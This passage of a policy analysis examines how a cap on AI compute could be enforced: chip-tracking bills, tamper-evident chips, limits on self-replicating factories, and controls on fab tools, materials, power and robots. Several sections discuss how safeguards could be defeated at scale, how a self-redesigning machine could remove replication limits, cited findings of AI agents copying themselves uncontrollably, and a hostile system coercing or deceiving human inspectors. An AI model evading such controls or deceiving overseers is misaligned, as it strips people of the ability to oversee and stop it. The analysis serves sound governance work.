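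*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed for the annual defence bill in June 2026, would require some way of detecting when exported AI chips are diverted. This could be a periodic audit, a company's assurance that it still controls the chips, or a location check. The amendment does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch or a location check that needs new hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

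Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner might have time to move chips before auditors arrive. Stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the law passed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia did not comment.

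The bill is not yet law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that members want in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

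The Act would help regulators enforce a future cap by giving them a better idea of where chips are, but it would not stop a missing chip from working.

### Effects on repair, salvage and manufacture

| Safeguard | Hidden repair | Salvage | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident seal | No effect unless an inspector sees the chip | Helps identify a stolen chip once someone finds it | None |
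| Enclosure that disables the chip | Prevents repairs inside the enclosure | Chip is usable only with its enclosure intact | None |
| Expiring licence | Even a repaired chip stops without a new licence | Chip stops when unplugged and needs a new licence | None |

Tamper-evident chips hinder salvage most, because under Petrie's design a chip loses its remaining allowance as soon as a robot unplugs it. In the stock model, *s* counts working chips, so chips locked this way add nothing to it. A salvager could still use fans, cables and power supplies from the same server.

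Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a search would miss about a million accelerators. None of these would have such locks, and most could still be working a decade later. They would also become more valuable to a violator as new chips became harder to misuse. Safeguards on new chips would therefore need to come with an effort to collect or retrofit the old ones.

Repair is harder to handle because honest owners need it too. Chinese workshops keep restricted processors in use by moving them to new circuit boards. A flexHEG enclosure would treat that as an attack, and it would react the same way to a well-meaning technician. If each GPU had a 3.5 percent chance of a serious fault in a year, as in the Titan supercomputer, about a quarter of enclosures holding eight GPUs would have at least one faulty GPU within a year. Petrie and Aarne want the design either to allow regular maintenance or to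 keep running when some of its hardware fails, and they want few false alarms.

If the rules allow technicians to open enclosures, inspectors need a way to tell repairs from tampering. A site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 3,500 serious faults a year. Suppose its owner also tampered with 100 GPUs and called it repair. The broken seals would look the same, so the owner should have to report each fault before opening anything, keep the failed part and fit a numbered replacement seal. If close examination always exposed tampering, an inspector who examined 100 of the 3,600 opened GPUs at random would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one tampered GPU.

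Autonomous repair makes this log less trustworthy, because the robots doing the work would probably also write the records. Inspectors would need evidence outside the robots' control, such as from their own cameras and seals. The American proposal allows time to fix a faulty security mechanism and requires a company that vouches for its chips to do the repairs itself or supervise them directly. It doesn't specify whether supervision by software would count.

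Neither design protects against the manufacture of new chips, because a hidden factory would leave the safeguards out. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with states, which could gradually leave an agreement by going back to making chips without flexHEG. If inspectors can enter a factory, they could take apart a sample of finished chips to check the circuits, even if robots did all the work.

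Safeguards could still make homemade chips less useful. Scher and Thiergart note that a flexHEG processor could control which other chips its own chip communicates with. It could keep that chip out of any cluster with unprotected hardware, leaving homemade chips to work by themselves. If every legal new chip had a safeguard, a new chip without one would be clear evidence of a violation.

### Does tampering scale?

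The case for imperfect safeguards depends largely on how hard they are to defeat in bulk. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, suggested that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Ansari considers attacks at that scale economically implausible even for states. Neither says how much of the difficulty comes from a shortage of skilled people, the part that automation could remove.

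A simple formula separates the costs. Let *L* be the cost of labour for each attempt, *M* the cost of equipment time, *V* the value of the chip and *p* the chance of success. If a failed attempt ruins the chip, the average cost of each unlocked chip is:

(L + M + (1 − p)V) / p

The figures in this example are invented, except for the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000. Suppose each attempt to unlock a chip requires $20,000 of labour and $5,000 of equipment, and half of all attempts fail and ruin the chip. Each success then costs an average of $81,000, not counting the price of the unlocked chip itself. Free labour would cut this to $41,000, still more than the price of a new chip. If automation also raised the success rate to 90 percent, the cost would fall to $9,000. The higher success rate alone would save a violator more than free labour alone.

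Petrie's many small blocks make the attacker's skill even more important. If an attacker has to get past all 10,000 blocks without damaging the chip, and succeeds at each with probability *r*, the chip survives with probability *r*^10,000. At 99.9 percent per block, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive. At 99.99 percent, 37 percent would survive, and at 99.999 percent, 90 percent would. The blocks would therefore stop almost every attempt by a slightly clumsy attacker but few by an extremely precise one, and machines may eventually become that precise.

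Equipment would still limit the pace. If each attempt tied up a specialised instrument for a week and half of the attempts failed, unlocking 10,000 chips in a year would take about 385 instruments. An automated workforce could run them day and night, but it would have to buy or build them first. Robots still struggle with server cables, so they are probably a long way from working inside a chip.

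Design flaws are a more immediate worry because an attacker who found one could exploit it on every chip. Having many blocks wouldn't help if they all shared a mistake or if someone stole a signing key. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mistake can't disable them all. Ansari thinks the more serious threat from states is sabotage during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run.

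AI is likely to get good at finding such flaws before it can work on chips by hand, because it is far better at programming than at physical tasks. Scher and Thiergart list highly capable AI among the main difficulties for verification in general.

The American proposal would at least require the Commerce Secretary to estimate the cost of defeating the safeguards at scale. The Secretary would make the first estimate within two years of enactment and repeat it annually for three years. An estimate based only on specialists' current wages would miss the effect of automation, so the Secretary would also need to test how often machines succeed in defeating the safeguards.

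## Can replication be limited by design?

Locks on chips don't restrict the chips that a hidden factory makes for itself. Engineers could instead design a factory to copy itself only a set number of times, or only with supplies from someone else. Alex Ellery, whose proposed lunar machine would use vacuum tubes, has worked on such limits since at least 2019, at first with the computer scientist A. E. Eiben. The limits look fairly good against accidents but poor against a machine that can redesign itself. Almost none of them would affect a machine whose builder had left them out.

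### How quickly the copies add up

Ellery and Eiben consider a machine on the Moon that makes two copies of itself in each generation, as does every copy, for 13 generations. They estimate the population by adding up powers of three:

P = 3 + 3² + 3³ + … + 3¹³ = (3¹⁴ − 3) / 2 = 2,391,483

That is about 2.4 million machines, but the sum counts some of them more than once. Each machine still exists after making two copies, so the population triples in each generation and the final total is 3¹³, or 1,594,323. Ellery (2021), in *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread*, uses this lower figure and assumes that each ten-tonne factory takes six months to build. The whole expansion therefore takes six and a half years, with two-thirds of the machines appearing in the last six months.

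Ellery estimates that sending the first factory would cost $7.5 billion, or $750,000 a kilogram. Spread over 1.6 million factories, the cost falls to about 47 cents a kilogram. The growth that makes the machine dangerous is also the reason to build it, so a safeguard that prevented all growth would defeat the purpose.

### Withholding supplies

Ellery and Eiben propose several layers of protection, an idea they take from the Royal Navy's air defences:

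1. One central factory builds every machine, so no machine can build another.
2. Earth supplies sodium and chlorine, in the form of salt, and can stop the shipments.
3. A depot near the Moon's south pole supplies tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid debris, and can also stop.
4. The machines' neural circuits have fixed connection strengths, so the machines can't learn.
5. The machines can receive messages but not send them, so they can't pool their computing power.
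6. Error-correcting codes keep the design the same from one copy to the next.

Central production would work, but Ellery and Eiben reject it as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. The fixed circuits are also a problem because printed circuits vary slightly, so someone has to adjust each one after manufacture. A machine that could make those adjustments itself would be partly able to learn.

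The two embargoes would stop a lot of production. Without salt, the factory could not make clear glass, silicone or one type of permanent magnet, and it could not renew the chemicals it uses to refine metal. Without the four metals, it could not make other magnets, hard tool steel or the electrodes for its vacuum tubes. Either embargo would make it very hard to build new motors. Existing machines could keep running until they wore out.

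Salt is scarce on the Moon, but according to Ellery's slides, lunar soil contains about 30 parts per million of chlorine, so 20 cubic metres of it hold a kilogram. The NASA team's design needed 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. At that ratio, a ten-tonne factory would process 450 tonnes of soil, which contain about 13 kilograms of chlorine. Whether that would be enough depends on how much chlorine the plant loses in recycling. The metals may also have other sources, because debris from asteroid impacts is not confined to one crater.

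That embargo would be useless on Earth, where salt is everywhere. Ellery and Eiben say it would not work on Mars either. To limit replication on Earth, a factory would have to depend on something much harder to obtain. The best candidate is the imported chips that nearly closed designs already need.

### Keeping the design from drifting

Some errors in copying the blueprint might make a machine copy itself faster or ignore its limits, and its descendants would then spread. Error-correcting codes guard against this by adding extra bits that the machine uses to find and repair mistakes.

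The simplest code stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong with probability:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

Ellery and Eiben call one error per million bits typical for spacecraft communications. At that rate, a majority vote among three copies reduces errors to three per trillion bits, and five copies would reduce them to about one in 10¹⁷. Storing several copies wastes memory, so Ellery and Eiben also recommend more efficient codes, nested inside one another.

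The target error rate is one wrong bit in 10¹⁵. If the blueprint is a billion bits long (125 megabytes), making 1.6 million copies at that rate would be expected to introduce fewer than two errors in total. At one in 10⁹, a rate that space systems routinely achieve, each copy would contain one error on average.

Freitas and Merkle suggest catching any remaining errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole blueprint. If the number came out wrong, the machine would stop building or even destroy itself. They also expect random errors to break an engineered machine far more often than they improve it. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler makes a similar argument about mechanical replicators, and Freitas and Merkle use it to support designs that can copy themselves but can't build everything. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* replies that evolution acts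 on the stored design, so a rigid body doesn't protect against it if small changes to the code produce other workable machines.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, is more optimistic. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of replications needed to send a probe to every star in the galaxy. Many people never get cancer, and Wiley expects deliberate engineering to do at least as well as evolution. That may be true eventually, but a newly designed factory would not have had hundreds of millions of years of testing.

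Codes also miss any fault that isn't in the stored data. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who points out that a badly made robot arm might build other arms with the same defect, even if the blueprint has no errors.

Such defects might eventually stop replication by themselves. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, uses a toy model in which each generation works 5 percent less well than its parent:

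S(n) = 0.95ⁿ

Here S is the share of the original function that remains after n generations. Copying stops when S falls below 10 percent, which takes 45 generations, far too late to serve as a safeguard. If every machine still made its two copies, 45 generations of ten-tonne factories would weigh about 400 times as much as the Moon. To stop growth at the 13th generation, each copy would have to lose about 16 percent of its parent's function, and few people would want to buy such a machine.

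### A counter modelled on ageing cells

Most human cells stop dividing after roughly 50 divisions, a cutoff called the Hayflick limit. Their chromosomes end in telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that get shorter each time the cell divides. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a mechanical equivalent. Each machine's memory would have a tail of blank cells, one for every generation allowed. Replication would then go as follows:

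1. The parent physically removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter starts to track the number of offspring in this generation, normally two.
3. The parent builds a blank memory for each offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. The parent copies the blueprint into the new memory.

If the counter starts with 13 cells and loses one each generation, the original machine and its first two offspring each have 12 after the first generation. After 13 generations, none are left and copying stops. Ellery prefers removing a cell to changing a stored number, because a memory fault could alter the number. Ellery and Eiben earlier suggested storing several copies of such a limit and taking a majority vote, as spacecraft do for critical functions. Error-correcting codes would protect the instructions that make the machine stop when the counter runs out.

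The offspring counter is the weak point, because if it sticks, the parent can keep making copies without shortening its tail again. Ellery compares this with cancer, in which most tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. He concludes that counting mechanisms are "vulnerable to cancerous runaway".

A machine that made only one copy per generation would not need the second counter. Ellery objects that reaching 1.5 million machines would then take 20 or 21 generations, compared with 13 if each machine made two copies. But if a machine builds two copies one after the other, each generation takes twice as long, so 13 of those generations take longer than 21 single-copy ones. The riskier two-copy design is faster only if a machine can build both copies at once.

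Even a very reliable counter could fail somewhere in a population this large. Suppose one copy in a million loses its counter and passes the fault on. Ellery and Eiben's 2.4 million copies would produce about two unlimited lineages, and so would the corrected figure of 1.6 million. With the lower figure, the chance of at least one unlimited lineage is about 80 percent. If such a lineage kept up the same pace, it would reach 1.6 million machines in another six and a half years. To keep the chance of this kind of failure below 1 percent, the counter would have to fail in fewer than one copy in about 160 million.

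Three counters with a majority vote would cut the expected number of escapes from 1.6 to about 0.000005 if each counter failed independently, once in a million copies. But a fault in the part that reads all three counters could disable them together, so the real improvement might be much smaller.

Ellery's last layer is a computer virus stored in the machine's own memory. If the machine started building a third offspring in one generation, the virus would overwrite the settings of its neural circuits. He first considered setting every connection to zero, but stray metal filaments might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. The virus would instead make each network output only its own settings, which would leave the machine unable to build anything. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes a similar idea and warns that mutation could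 weaken a kill code.

In his 2025 paper on alien probes, Ellery writes that layered codes and generation limits can prevent drift, and cites his two earlier papers, in which he was much less confident. In the 2019 paper, he concluded that some drift appears inevitable in a growing population, and that partial control is worse than none because it creates an illusion of control. Nobody has yet built a machine that could test either view.

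### Machines that don't carry the plans

Another approach keeps the blueprint out of the machines that replicate. In the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle describe, only simple constructors multiply. A central computer holds the plans and transmits them one step at a time to the constructors, which stop building when the signal stops. Merkle once called them "gutless wonders", able to carry out an instruction such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left" but not to work out the next step.

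In living cells, the nucleus similarly sends out chemical instructions, which up to ten million ribosomes follow to make proteins. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which blocking one kind of instruction cut production of the corresponding protein by 98 percent.

This safeguard works only if the machine stops when it receives no signal, just as a chip with an expiring licence stops when the licence isn't renewed. The rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, required a robot's motors and weapons to lose power within one second of the robot losing its radio signal. A factory would need an equally strict rule, which its owner might dislike because every broken transmitter would halt production.

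Broadcasting suits large numbers of identical machines that do the same thing in a controlled container. A mining robot has to respond to the rock in front of it, so 1.6 million of them could not all follow the same detailed instructions. They would need some programs of their own, and designers would have to decide which steps to reserve for the broadcast. Leaving the plans out of each robot also saves little space now. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, notes that the broadcast design was originally a way to make robots smaller, but even a cheap computer now has a gigabyte of memory.

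Who controls the transmitter matters most. A broadcast can strongly limit the machines that depend on it if people control the transmitter, but if an AI controls it, the broadcast gives the AI control of the constructors and does not limit the AI itself.

Sitaker also suggests leaving one step of construction to a person, such as fitting a fuse. In the last generation of Ellery's expansion, people would have to fit about 5,800 fuses a day. They would notice the growth, but their employer would have a good reason to automate the job.

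Sitaker also suggests using two types of machine, each able to build only the other. Neither could multiply alone, so keeping them apart would prevent exponential growth.

### Is copying the right thing to limit?

A machine can be dangerous without being able to copy itself. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary nanofactories. The first turns simple chemicals into tiny building blocks and assembles them into products. The second only assembles blocks that its owner has bought. The second could copy itself fairly easily because it would be made of the same blocks. The first would need perhaps a hundred times as much machinery to copy itself, yet a government that wanted to develop its own nanotechnology would learn far more from it. The post concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a measure of risk.

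The example is a good warning for anyone designing a compute cap. A rule against self-replication would cover a robot factory that imports all its AI chips, but not a secret chip plant that can't copy itself.

But "essentially worthless" is an overstatement. Both nanofactories need supplies that must be bought, so neither can grow without a seller. Copying matters much more in a factory that also makes its own chips, so regulators would need to know what a factory can make and how far it can copy itself.

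### Redesign and refusal

Random errors are much easier to guard against than deliberate changes. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes server software that buys hosting for its own copies. Each copy inherits a "caution" setting that mutates slightly, and the program keeps the setting between 0.35 and 0.9 so that no copy spawns too aggressively. These bounds work as long as the mutations affect only the setting, but a system that could rewrite its own program could remove them.

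A machine capable of redesign could remove most physical limits on replication. For example, it could build offspring without a counter that limits copying, then use error-correcting codes to preserve the new design perfectly. Whether it would remove such limits depends on its goals. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found signs of uncontrolled copying in several AI models running as software agents, although explicit reasoning tended to make their copying less risky. This is weak evidence about factories, but it is a reason not to assume that a capable system will keep its limits.

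| Limit | Would it bind a machine that can redesign itself? | Would it bind a machine whose builder never adopted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Central production | Only while the machine can't build a factory of its own | No |
| Withheld materials | Until it finds another source or a substitute | Only if it needs them and someone else controls the supply |
| Fixed circuits, receive-only radio | No, if it can build different circuits or a transmitter | No |
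| Error-correcting codes | No; they would preserve the new design too | No |
| Generation counter | No, if it can build offspring without one | No |
| Broadcast instructions | Only if it can't write or store its own | No |

Withheld materials are the partial exception in the last column because a shortage affects every machine that needs the material, whoever built it. A builder could still avoid the limit by stockpiling the material or choosing a design that doesn't use it.

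Past efforts to persuade builders to limit replication relied mostly on voluntary compliance. In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute, an American group that promotes nanotechnology, drew up guidelines with help from Freitas and Merkle. By their account, the guidelines recommended artificial "vitamins", broadcast control, built-in termination dates and encrypted blueprints that any copying error would scramble. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both men, was the first company to support the guidelines.

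In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines. The final law called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly".

Freitas and Merkle want governments to ban replicators that lack such safeguards. Against individuals and states that break the law, they would rely on defences like those used against harmful organisms. A compute cap faces the same difficulty, since the builder of a secret factory has already decided to break the rules.

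Design limits would be more useful in factories that operate legally, such as those Plan A would allow in monitored zones. They could prevent an accident from turning a permitted factory into one that replicates without limit. Inspectors could also check Ellery's counter, because the number of blank cells left in a machine's tail is the number of generations it can still produce.

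## What could governments control instead of chips?

Chips made in a secret factory can lack every built-in limit, but the factory still needs machines, materials and power. Governments already control some of these, mostly because of trade disputes and military rivalry. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight AI treaty proposals, and their tables have no entry for refined materials, robots or factory automation. Only two proposals include export controls on chip-making equipment, while five include monitoring of electricity use.

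### Chip-making tools

Lithography machines are probably the easiest alternative to count. They are huge, few companies make them, and the maker normally installs and services each one. Export offices could keep a register of machines and owners, and inspectors could check it on site.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Members could usually sell each other AI chips, but selling the equipment to make them would need consensus on the treaty's governing council. A chip lasts a few years, whereas a country that bought the equipment could build up a chip industry and then leave the treaty. For inspections, Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. But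 thousands of chips fit in a suitcase, so inspectors at a fab would have to work inside. If monitoring failed everywhere, the fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips. Ansari notes that electricity readings could help confirm that a fab had shut down.

American export controls on chip-making tools have had no substantive update since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the main proposal to extend them, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the act would ban exports to China of deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the United States extended its own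 controls to their products.

Freifeld reported for Reuters that a later version of the bill was milder but kept a countrywide restriction on the more advanced "immersion" DUV machines. The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called it "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026) and was taking his objections to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

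The bill also covers servicing. Senator Kim's office, which supports the bill, complains that allied firms can sell China tools and servicing that American firms can't. A servicing ban works because owners need the maker's engineers and spare parts. An autonomous system that could diagnose and fix its own tools would escape that ban long before it could build a lithography machine, so the register of machines would still be useful after the servicing ban had stopped working.

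Neither would do much about very old technology. Fabs made 90-nanometre chips, such as the one in the GeForce 8800, without immersion machines, and the draft treaty's rules on tools cover only advanced chips.

### Refined materials and chemicals

China already licenses exports of some critical materials. Since April 2025, its exporters have needed case-by-case approval to sell seven rare-earth elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the powerful magnets in many compact motors. Global Rift puts China's share of rare-earth refining above 90 percent, so its customs officers can see more of the market than any other country can.

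China imposes and suspends other export controls as trade talks proceed. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of a wider set of rare-earth rules by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). It also suspended, until 27 January 2027, a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). A treaty couldn't rely on a control that one government turns on and off for leverage in negotiations.

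Tracking silicon is also a poor way to find a small fab. Matching sixteen H100s with GeForce 8800s would take about 230 wafers, weighing roughly 29 kilograms in total. Even matching 10,000 H100s would take only about 18 tonnes of wafers, while solar-panel makers use hundreds of thousands of tonnes of purified silicon a year. Photoresist and specialised gases would be better to track because they have fewer makers and fewer uses.

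A self-manufacturing system could replace some of these supplies. It could take magnets from scrapped motors or build heavier motors that need no rare earths. To replace photoresist, it would need its own chemical industry, so restricting photoresist would be a stronger control than restricting the metals, at least until the system had stockpiled enough.

### Electricity

Utilities already meter their customers, so a government could ask them to report any large, steady load. Ansari rates this as usable now for finding big sites, but load data can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling without other evidence. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Cryptocurrency mines would cause many of the false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 mines in the United States, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

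A system that made its own electricity would not appear in a utility's records, but satellite images might show its generators. If solar panels average 40 watts per square metre over the year, sixteen H100s with their supporting equipment would need about 400 square metres of panels, the size of a large barn roof. Matching them with GeForce 8800s would take more than 100,000 square metres, or about 14 football pitches, before counting cooling or the host computers. Controlling electricity would therefore work much better against crude homemade chips than against modern chips that someone keeps repairing.

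The United States restricted some power equipment in July 2026, when the FCC banned new imports of foreign-made inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries for ordinary use. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that the FCC was worried about cybersecurity and supply chains. The same decision banned new imports of foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots.

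### Robots and their motors

The U.S. ban on robot imports is the most important 2026 rule on humanoids, but it doesn't limit how many robots anyone may own. It followed a White House task force's finding that foreign robots could endanger critical infrastructure (CBS News, *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*, 2026). Chinese firms have about 85 percent of the world market. An analyst quoted by ABC News expected the ban to protect American developers from competition without slowing Chinese developers much. If so, the ban could lead to two large robot industries instead of one.

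Congress is moving in the same direction. The GUARD Act, a bill from June 2026, would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other designated adversaries. It would automatically restrict any robot they did not review within a year (IANS, *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears*, 2026). The House has also passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, 2026).

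In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) focus more on what robots can do than on where they come from. They worry that a hostile state or an AI could hijack millions of robots that people already own. They are most concerned about robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI).

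Their main design rule is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never picks anything up would have no hands, and one with a simple job would have a small processor. They also suggest these rules for mobile robots:

- AGI may not run a robot's control software, or write or download such software without a person's authorisation.
- Robots may receive wireless signals only from authorised sources.
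- Software updates may happen only over a cable, at an authorised charging station.
- Authorised people must always have a secure way to take control, and the robot must be able to shut down safely.

Most of these would make it harder for an AI to use other people's robots for repairs. The preference for specialised machines helps less, since a few specialised robots may be enough to keep servers running. Vermeer and colleagues see few, if any, restrictions that would be worth applying everywhere and have no economic cost, and they expect the number of robots to make audits difficult. Their rules also depend on manufacturers cooperating, and a system that built its own robots could ignore those rules.

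Regulators could count robots or their actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints. If manufacturers build 60,000 humanoids in 2026, as TechNode forecasts, and each has about 30 powered joints, a register of that year's actuators would have 1.8 million entries. That is manageable, but factories also make billions of ordinary electric motors, so the register would have to focus on parts with few other uses, such as compact precision gearboxes. It would be more useful against manufacture, which needs many robots, than against repair, because a small hidden cluster needs so few repairs that one unregistered robot might handle them.

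### Automation of fabs and mines

Inspectors at a fab or a mine could record how long the site runs unattended and which jobs still need staff. This would be a local version of the headcount that Cotra wants for the whole AI industry. Labour and mine-safety inspectors already visit such places. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an economy in which machines extract materials, assemble robots, and build factories and chips. It predicts that demand will come first for humanoids, because most equipment suits human workers. The first sign of automation might therefore be falling staff numbers at existing plants, before anyone builds a plant without people.

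No government seems to have proposed a limit on automating fabs or mines. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research on better ways to make AI chips but explicitly permits research on industrial automation that doesn't advance general AI. It doesn't settle which rule would apply to a robot that repairs lithography machines. Vermeer and colleagues come closest, suggesting that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. Fabs use some very toxic gases, so such a ban might keep people in part of the fabs' supply chain.

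A government could also restrict the knowledge available to the machines. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that limiting an AI system's knowledge and direct control matters more than limiting its intelligence alone. For chip-making, that could mean keeping a fab's settings and fault records out of training data. Luuk tested the framework only in simulations of abstract search problems, so the results are weak evidence about factories. But the idea targets the unwritten knowledge that fabs depend on, which companies have a commercial reason to teach to AI.

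### Keeping a step in human hands

A more direct approach would require a person to carry out some necessary step, such as releasing each batch of wafers. Vermeer and colleagues similarly want human monitoring at crucial points in every hazardous operation.

The staff time required depends mostly on how often the person has to act. Take a fab that makes 1,000 wafers a week in batches of 25, with 500 steps per batch and five minutes for each approval. Approving every step would take about 1,670 hours a week, or 42 full-time staff. Approving only the finished batches would take less than three and a half hours. The second rule would face less commercial pressure, but the person would know much less about what the fab had done.

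*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which that pressure leads companies to automate one department at a time until almost nobody oversees the whole. Executives who try to bring people back fall behind their competitors, and companies facing regulation threaten to move abroad. But some required human jobs have survived for decades. Scher and colleagues point out that American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors on site, and that every commercial nuclear plant has two resident inspectors. Those rules last partly because they bind every domestic competitor. A treaty could similarly bind competitors in all its member countries, though a country that stayed out would have a cost advantage.

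Deception is harder to deal with, because a person who sees only what the machines display could approve something quite different from what the factory is making. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that the human power to override means little without trained staff, audit trails and clear legal responsibility. A second inspector adds nothing if both inspectors read the same false screen, but if they have separate evidence and each independently catches 90 percent of false records, together they will miss only 1 percent.

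Approval is harder to coerce when more people have to agree. Suppose a hostile system has a 5 percent chance of coercing any given inspector. If any one of ten can approve a batch, it has a 40 percent chance of finding one who gives in. If three particular inspectors all have to approve, its chance falls to about 1 in 8,000, as long as it can't threaten all three at once. Choosing inspectors from rival countries would make such a joint threat harder.

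A secret factory could ignore any legal requirement of this kind. Only a production step that the machines can't do would stop them, and only until they learned to do it.

### The case for acting early

Supporters of an early cap want to impose it while chip-making still needs people and a few known plants. Ansari expects manufacturing to become less concentrated in the 2030s. Scher and colleagues add that delay lets hardware spread and gives governments time to build large secret facilities, which probably don't exist yet. If the world's stock of chips grew fivefold before a treaty began and searchers missed the same share, the million or so chips they might miss today would become five million.

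Delay also changes what inspectors have to look for. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must monitor what finished models do as well as stop new training runs, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

A country that broke a cap early on would also need longer to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They don't recommend this, because they think inspectors can track chips that do useful work. But that estimate is for a human workforce. If automated factories could rebuild the industry in two years, dismantling it would give only two years' warning.

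The time gained would also depend on who joined the pause. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

Better algorithms could also use up the time gained by an early cap. At the historical rate, ten years of progress would make the same compute about 59,000 times as effective, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. But their draft leaves industrial automation largely unrestricted, so ordinary companies could spend the same decade building automated fabs that would make a cap hard to enforce. An early cap would gain more time if governments also monitored that automation.

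### The case against broad control

Critics object that whoever controlled the world's computing hardware would have great power and might never give it up. Enriched uranium, to which Aguirre compares compute, has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and governments can control it without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and the critics know of no technical way to block only dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy. Some of them accept export controls and identity checks for large cloud customers, but think strict worldwide controls could do more harm than the AI they were meant to stop.

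Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They also note that the American government already inspects nuclear sites, restricts some research and conducts extensive surveillance. They argue that shared international control, narrow powers and openness would reduce the risk of abuse. Under their plan, companies would keep their data centres, and nearly all individuals would be unaffected because of the 16-chip allowance.

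Both sides are comparing risks that nobody can measure. Let *e* be the amount by which controls reduce the chance of human extinction, *t* the amount by which they raise the chance of lasting tyranny, and *w* how bad that tyranny would be compared with extinction. Leaving aside economic costs, the controls are worth having if:

e > t × w

Suppose controls cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent and raise the chance of lasting tyranny by 2 percentage points. The controls are worthwhile if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if tyranny is three times as bad. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would lower the chance of tyranny, because it would prevent a worse concentration of power. Their critics believe it would raise that chance by a large amount.

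The reply to the critics gets weaker as the controls get broader. A register of lithography machines affects a small number of companies, while rules on motors, household robots or electricity could affect almost everyone. A chip cap would also have to become broader as compute requirements fell, and Scher and colleagues say it would not be morally desirable to monitor consumer computers. Governments therefore have good reason to start with chip-making tools and large fabs, and to avoid general surveillance of robots or electricity unless tests show that machines are close to making useful chips.

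The table compares the controls against an owner who is hiding from inspectors.

| Control | Who would count | Repair | Salvage | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making tools | Export offices, fab inspectors | No effect | No effect | Strong for advanced chips until machines can build the tools; weak for old ones |
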